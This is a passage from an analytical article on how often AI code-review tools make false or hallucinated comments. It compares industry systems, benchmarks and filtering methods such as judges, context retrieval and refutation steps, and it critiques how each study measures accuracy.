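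Atlassian trained the second filter on more than 53,000 comments, each labelled by whether the code's author later changed the line. The filter takes only the comment as input, not the code. It can learn that "Good job!" never leads to a change, but it can't check whether a diff contains a database query, so a well-written but false warning about SQL injection could easily pass.

This filter also needed retraining. When Atlassian extended the reviewer to all its projects, the share of comments that led to a change fell from about 40% to 33%. Retraining on 53,000 comments instead of 10,000 brought it back to about 40%. However, the share stayed steady when Atlassian switched the reviewer model from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

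Uber filters comments in several stages, according to *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025). A second prompt gives each comment a confidence score, and the required score depends on the programming language and the kind of comment. The system then merges duplicates and drops categories that developers have rarely found useful, such as remarks about style. Engineers who rate the comments mark 75% as useful, and Uber counts 65% as addressed.

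Uber's method of counting addressed comments can record a hallucination as a success. The system reviews the final version of the code five more times and counts the problem as fixed if none of these reviews repeats the comment. If the reviewer invents a certain problem in 20% of its reviews, the chance that five reviews all omit it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so about a third of such comments would count as addressed even if nobody had changed the code.

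Predicting developers' reactions is difficult even for models trained to do it. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether developers would reject comments from CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer. They reached an F1 of up to 64% by prompting large models and 76% by training small ones. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments, so predicting rejection every time would score about 72%, if the F1 refers to rejected comments and the test set had a similar mix.

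### True warnings that the diff can't support

Even a perfect judge would remove some useful comments under HalluJudge's definition of hallucination. For example, a change might pass an empty value to a function in another file and cause that function to crash. A reviewer that warns about the crash would be right, but the diff doesn't show how the function handles empty values, so the claim is ungrounded and the comment counts as hallucinated.

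Many correct review comments depend on information outside the changed lines. For the benchmark *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 80 experienced software engineers checked review comments on 200 pull requests and recorded how much of the program a reviewer would need to see to write each one. Of the 1,505 comments they confirmed as correct, 754 (50%) needed only the block of changed lines, 518 (34%) needed the rest of the file, and 233 (15%) needed other files or information about the pull request. A judge that saw only the changed block and applied HalluJudge's definition strictly could reject up to half of these correct comments.

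The share at Atlassian is probably lower, because RovoDev writes its comments mainly from the diff. But RovoDev also uses the pull request's description and the related task in Jira, Atlassian's system for tracking work, while the judge is given only the diff and the comment. If the task requires an error message and the programmer forgot to add one, RovoDev could correctly point this out, but the judge would find no support for the comment in the diff.

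One remedy is to give the judge everything the reviewer had. Each check would then cost more, and if the reviewer searches the whole repository, the judge might have to as well. A cheaper option is to add a "can't tell" verdict, like the "unsure" label in the Melbourne study. HalluJudge's multi-step prompt already includes an instruction to consider whether the diff provides enough context, but the 0-to-4 scale has no score for a comment that the diff neither supports nor contradicts. With a "can't tell" verdict, a filter could drop the `isPresent()` comment immediately, because the diff contradicts it, and look up the function in the other file before deciding whether to keep the comment about the crash.

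## Deployed code reviewers: false findings and missing context

Open-source projects review code in public, so anyone can read developers' replies to an AI reviewer. Lin and colleagues used these replies to study CodeRabbit, which has more than 200,000 installations on GitHub. They collected 332,693 comments that CodeRabbit posted in 239 projects between September 2023 and September 2025, and kept the 31,073 that a developer had answered.

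The researchers read 297 of these comments alongside the diffs and replies, and worked out a set of categories. GPT-5.1 then labelled the rest from the comment and the reply, without the diff. On the 297, its agreement with the researchers was a kappa of 0.74. (The paper calls the 297 comments 10% of the dataset, but they are about 1%.)

| Developer's response | Comments | Share of answered comments |
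|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 11,297 | 36.4% |
| Started a discussion between people | 2,276 | 7.3% |
| Rejected as a false positive | 7,570 | 24.4% |
| Rejected because the flaw was a deliberate trade-off | 4,141 | 13.3% |
| Rejected as a matter of preference | 3,204 | 10.3% |
| Rejected as outside the scope of the change | 1,763 | 5.7% |
| Rejected as redundant | 822 | 2.6% |

A false positive here is a comment about a problem that didn't exist, which makes it a hallucination. The paper reports that 43.3% of rejected comments were false positives, which is equivalent to 24.4% of answered comments and 2.3% of all comments CodeRabbit posted. The true rate is unknown because developers left 91% of the comments unanswered, and they may ignore false comments as easily as true ones.

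The labelling probably overstated how often developers rejected comments. GPT-5.1 had to choose "rejected" unless the developer accepted the comment or tagged another person, so a developer who only asked CodeRabbit a question counted as rejecting its comment.

The method also relies on the developer's judgment of whether a finding is false. In one of the paper's examples of a false positive, CodeRabbit warned that setting a value called `state` to a user's Slack ID was a security risk. The developer replied that a later step needed the ID. If this was the `state` value that protects a login from forgery, it should be unpredictable, and the warning may well have been correct.

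The share of accepted comments rose by about half a percentage point a month, and the share of rejected ones fell at the same rate. The share of rejections that were false positives showed no clear trend. If that share stayed at 43% while the rejection rate fell from 62% to 50%, false positives would have fallen from about 27% of answered comments to 22%. That is a modest improvement over two years in which CodeRabbit changed both its underlying models and the software around them.

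### Accepted, resolved or changed

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* covers 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects. It counts a comment as resolved if someone clicked GitHub's "resolve" button on its thread. By that measure, developers resolved 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

The button only roughly indicates whether developers accepted a comment. The researchers read 470 unresolved comments that had replies and found that developers had accepted 114 of them (24%) without clicking the button. AI agents, rather than developers, had closed about 1,600 of the resolved threads. Only 7% of the unresolved comments had any reply, so the reasons for leaving the rest open are unknown.

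The researchers labelled 67 of the 470 comments as incorrect suggestions but only four of those as hallucinations, a term they used only for invented assumptions about the code. In one of the four, the reviewer warned that a change had removed Java setup steps that had never existed. The other 63 also contained false claims, such as a complaint about the grammar of a message that was already correct.

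Acceptance can be far lower when people judge every comment. *How Accurate Is AI Code Review?* (Shah, 2026), a guide from a company that sells an AI reviewer, cites a trial in which human reviewers accepted 8.1% of generated comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft. The guide also describes Google's rule for its conventional code checkers, which was to switch off any checker whose effective false-positive rate reached 10%.

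| Measure | Examples | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer accepts the comment in a reply | CodeRabbit, 36% of answered comments | Everything that developers silently fixed or ignored |
| The developer dismisses the comment in a reply | CodeRabbit, 56% of answered comments | Whether the comment was false or just unwanted |
| Someone marks the thread as resolved | Copilot, 73%; Codex, 55% | Whether anyone agreed with the comment |
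| The code changes afterwards | OpenAI's internal Codex reviewer, 53%; Atlassian's RovoDev, 39% | Whether the change was needed, and fixes made later elsewhere |

These percentages can hardly be compared. For example, the two Codex figures, 53% and 55%, come from different projects and different measures, so the gap between them has no useful meaning.

### When a developer disputes a comment

In 39 of the 470 discussions, developers disagreed with the tool's comment or questioned its basis. One wrote, "are you sure? check where this docker file is used", and asked the tool to explain how its suggestion would work.

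Much less is known about whether the tools respond well. Lin and colleagues had CodeRabbit's replies in their data but didn't analyse them. Only 9% of the discussions had more than two replies. Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh note in *Interrogative Comments Posed by Review Comment Generators* that language models can answer a programmer's reply, but that it is unclear whether those answers are correct. Their experiments used older models and didn't include replies.

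As with retractions, a useful test would need to include disputes over both true and false comments. CodeRabbit stores lessons from developers' feedback and uses them in later reviews, so if it accepts a developer's mistaken objection, it could stop reporting a real problem beyond the current conversation. It also doesn't always learn from valid feedback. One developer had to remind it of an earlier request to file a certain issue in a different repository.

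A reviewer can avoid some disputes by asking a question instead of making a claim. Kazemi and colleagues found that 48% of comments from Meta's LLaMA2 and 65% from DBRX, another open model, contained questions, compared with 40% of human comments on the same project. People mostly used questions to make suggestions, while the models mostly asked for more context. A question can't be false, but answering it takes a developer's time, and the answer is useful only if the tool can act on it.

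### What CodeRabbit got wrong

Lin and colleagues attribute the 7,570 false positives to four causes:

| What CodeRabbit misunderstood | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The code under review | 43.4% | It warned that a function used two names without importing them, but the change had removed the function |
| The design or behaviour of the whole system | 43.0% | It objected to the use of the Slack ID described above |
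| Code in other files | 10.3% | It found no code to validate a new type of request, but a function in another file did this |
| The project's development process | 3.3% | – |

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers assigned the causes, so the shares are best read as rough estimates. Surprisingly, though, misreading the code under review was about four times as common as missing something in another file. More context wouldn't fix a comment that contradicts code the reviewer was already given.

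CodeRabbit copies the whole repository and maps how its parts depend on each other before it starts a review. So in many of the cases that make up the 10.3%, it probably could have opened the right file but didn't.

Knowledge of the whole system is harder to supply. In another example, CodeRabbit warned that a web page would keep requesting results forever. The developer explained that the server signals when there are no more. Reading the whole repository would settle this only if it included the server's code.

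### Reviewing code without a description

A reviewer also needs to know what the code is supposed to do. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz et al., 2025) tested this on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models. It used 492 short Python programs that AI tools had written in early 2023 for HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests, along with HumanEval's own 164 reference solutions. Of the AI-written programs, 234 passed their tests.

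The models had to judge whether each program was correct and return it either corrected or unchanged. The researchers called it a regression when a model changed a correct program and the new version failed its tests.

When given a description of the problem, GPT-4o broke 10.4% of the correct programs among the 492, and Gemini broke 13.5%. Without the description, Gemini's rate rose to 23.8%. The paper's highest figure, 24.8%, seems to come from the reference solutions, where Gemini's rate was 12.4% with a description and twice that without one. Shah's guide gives 24.8% as the rate for the 492 programs, apparently by mistake.

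The regression rate is much lower than the rate of false findings. Even with descriptions, GPT-4o found fault with about 58% of the reference solutions, but it broke only 10%. Most of its false findings therefore led to harmless edits. Some regressions also had nothing to do with hallucination. About 5% of all returned code had indentation or formatting errors, which counted as failures and could explain up to half of GPT-4o's regressions.

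### The same kind of test on current models

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat on current models, although it replicates a different study, by Jin and Chen. Six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged short programs against written requirements. The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix.

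| Models | Labels used for scoring | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five older models | Original | 60.7% |
| Six current models | Original | 20.3% |
| Six current models | Checked with stronger tests | 16.0% |
| Six current models | Also corrected by checking disputed programs against the requirements | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same programs, prompts and scoring, so newer models probably account for most of that drop, though some settings also differed. The current models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs, so they weren't just approving everything.

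The drop from 16.0% to 5.9% comes from correcting the answer key. Of the supposedly correct programs, 135 were rejected by at least one model, and 77 of these turned out to have real defects. Many of the defects were obscure, such as a wrong result for very large numbers. The 5.9% figure may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected.

This also affects the older experiment, because 17 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions failed the stronger tests. Some requirements are ambiguous and a few tests are wrong, so a failure doesn't always mean a defect, but some of GPT-4o's "false" findings may have been true. The corrections to the answer key are also a reason to be cautious about studies that count a finding as false because a developer said so.

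When the current models rejected correct HumanEval programs, 28% of their 75 proposed fixes failed the tests or didn't run. These broken fixes appeared in about 2.4% of all reviews of correct HumanEval programs, compared with 10% and 12% for the two models in the 2025 experiment. The lower rate is encouraging, though the prompts differed.

If 10 of 100 programs are buggy and the models wrongly reject 5.9% of correct programs, they would reject nearly all 10 buggy programs and about 5 of the 90 correct ones, so about a third of their rejections would be false.

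Real pull requests are also much harder to review than short programs with complete requirements. Shah cites a study in which the best of five models had an F1 of 0.847 on artificial bugs and 0.066 on real ones.

### Ways of supplying context

The simplest way to give a reviewer more context is to search the repository for passages that resemble the diff and add them to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried this on AACR-Bench, the set of 200 pull requests described in the previous section. They added three passages at a time, found either by matching words or by comparing meaning. Precision here is the share of a reviewer's comments that match one of the benchmark's 1,505 confirmed comments, so a true comment that isn't on the list counts as an error.

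They report that word matching cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision from 8.7% to 5.8% and nearly doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's, from 5.6% to 10.9%. Both effects are probably due to mislabelled models. In a separate table that breaks recall down by how much context each problem requires, Claude's figures average 43.6%, but the main table lists that average under GPT-5.2, and the other models' results are mixed up in the same way. With the labels corrected, neither kind of search changed any model's precision by more than one percentage point.

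This may be because a passage that resembles the diff often isn't the one a reviewer needs. For example, the code that calls a changed function can look nothing like the function itself.

Alternatively, the model can decide what to look up. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, its precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, but its recall fell from 43% to 10%. The other four models gained less than six percentage points of precision and also lost most of their recall.

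Conventional analysis programs can supply facts that don't depend on a language model. CodeRabbit runs more than 25 of them and passes the results to its model. Shah cites an experiment in which GPT-4 combined with CodeQL, a program that searches code for security flaws, found 55 of 120 known vulnerabilities, compared with 27 for CodeQL alone. This result shows better recall, but it doesn't show whether such programs reduce false comments.

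Running the code can also help, depending on what the reviewer runs. Farrag gave the models the results of running the examples in each requirement, and false rejections fell by only 1.5 percentage points. With the corrected labels, the drop was 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. The models could probably already work out most of these simple examples without running them.

Testing the proposed fix worked better. A filter by Jin and Chen runs the original program and the fix on the same new inputs. It cancels the finding if the two always behave identically, or if the fix fails where the original works. In Farrag's Python tests, the filter cut false rejections from 12.5% to 8.6%, but it also cancelled 11 correct findings. The filter needs code that can run on its own, which is much easier to provide for a short function than for a change to a large system.

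### How OpenCodeReview works

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCodeReview*, describe a reviewer from Alibaba that combines controlled access to the repository with a separate check for false comments. A review has four steps:

1. Fixed rules select the files to review, skipping generated code and files whose diffs are too long for the model. Each remaining file gets its own agent, with a checklist for that type of file.
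2. The agent looks up what it needs, within limits. It can read up to 500 lines of a file at a time, find files by name, search the repository for text, and see the changes to other files. By default, it stops after 30 rounds.
3. To report a problem, the agent submits a comment and quotes the code concerned. The program looks for the quotation in the diff and then in the rest of the file. If it finds no match, a language model tries to work out where the comment belongs.
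4. The same model then tries to refute each comment, using only the diff. It deletes a comment that the diff contradicts and keeps one that depends on code it can't see. It can't add or rewrite comments.

OpenCodeReview's final step handles missing context differently from HalluJudge. Both should reject the `isPresent()` comment from the first section, because the diff contradicts it. Only OpenCodeReview would keep a true warning about a crash in another file, but it would probably also keep the false warning about SQL injection, because the diff doesn't show the code that looks up the user.

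The same limit would apply to CodeRabbit's false positives. A check of this kind could catch comments based on a misreading of the changed code, which make up at most about 43% of the false positives, but few of those based on a misunderstanding of the wider system.

Allowing the second pass only to delete comments also seems sensible. Shah cites a test in which GPT-5.2 reviewed code with and without a self-reflection loop. The loop raised recall from 27% to 33% but lowered the ratio of useful comments to noise from 5.1 to 2.0.

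On AACR-Bench, OpenCodeReview with Claude Opus 4.6 had 33.9% precision, compared with 7.2% for Claude Code using the same model. Its recall was lower (20.0% against 28.9%), and it processed about a fifteenth as much text. Li and colleagues credit the refuting step for the higher precision, but they didn't test the tool without it. The comparison may favour their tool, because several of them helped build the benchmark and some of the benchmark's confirmed comments came from an Alibaba review system.

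### Changing only the model

Changing only the model while keeping the reviewing tool the same is the most direct way to test whether a better model writes fewer false comments. Li and colleagues did this with six models in OpenCodeReview and five of those six in Claude Code.

| Model | OpenCodeReview: precision | OpenCodeReview: recall | Claude Code: precision | Claude Code: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
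| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.9% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.8% | 11.7% | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.1% | 15.5% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.6% | 12.7% | 8.3% | 16.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.9% | 15.7% | 8.4% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.2% | 18.3% | 8.2% | 23.4% |

The two Claude models are the table's only example of an upgrade within one family. In OpenCodeReview, the newer model posted about half as many comments, and the number that matched no confirmed problem fell from 588 to 289. But it also found 42% fewer of the confirmed problems, and its precision rose by only 4 points, which could be chance. In Claude Code, the newer model's precision was more than double the older one's, but it found 56% fewer of the confirmed problems.

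The newer model was therefore mainly more selective. The upgrade lowered F1 from 25% to 18% in OpenCodeReview but raised it from 12% to 14% in Claude Code.

The choice of tool affected precision more than the choice of model. With each of the five shared models, OpenCodeReview's precision was at least twice Claude Code's. But Claude Code scored higher in the earlier test on the same benchmark, reaching 39.9% with Sonnet 4.5, so the version of the tool and the way researchers run it can apparently matter as much as the model.

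Evidence from everyday use is weaker. Atlassian saw no change in how often developers acted on RovoDev's comments when it replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CodeRabbit's comments became more acceptable over two years, but its software changed along with its models. Farrag's results show the largest improvement, on the simplest code.

None of these comparisons relates a model's false review comments to its general hallucination rate, so they can't show how much of a drop in general hallucination carries over to code review. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would make a good pair for such a test because their hallucination rates on *AA-Omniscience* are far apart, at 92% and 51%. Someone would need to run both in the same reviewer on the same pull requests, then check every unmatched comment against the whole repository to separate false comments from true ones that the benchmark missed.
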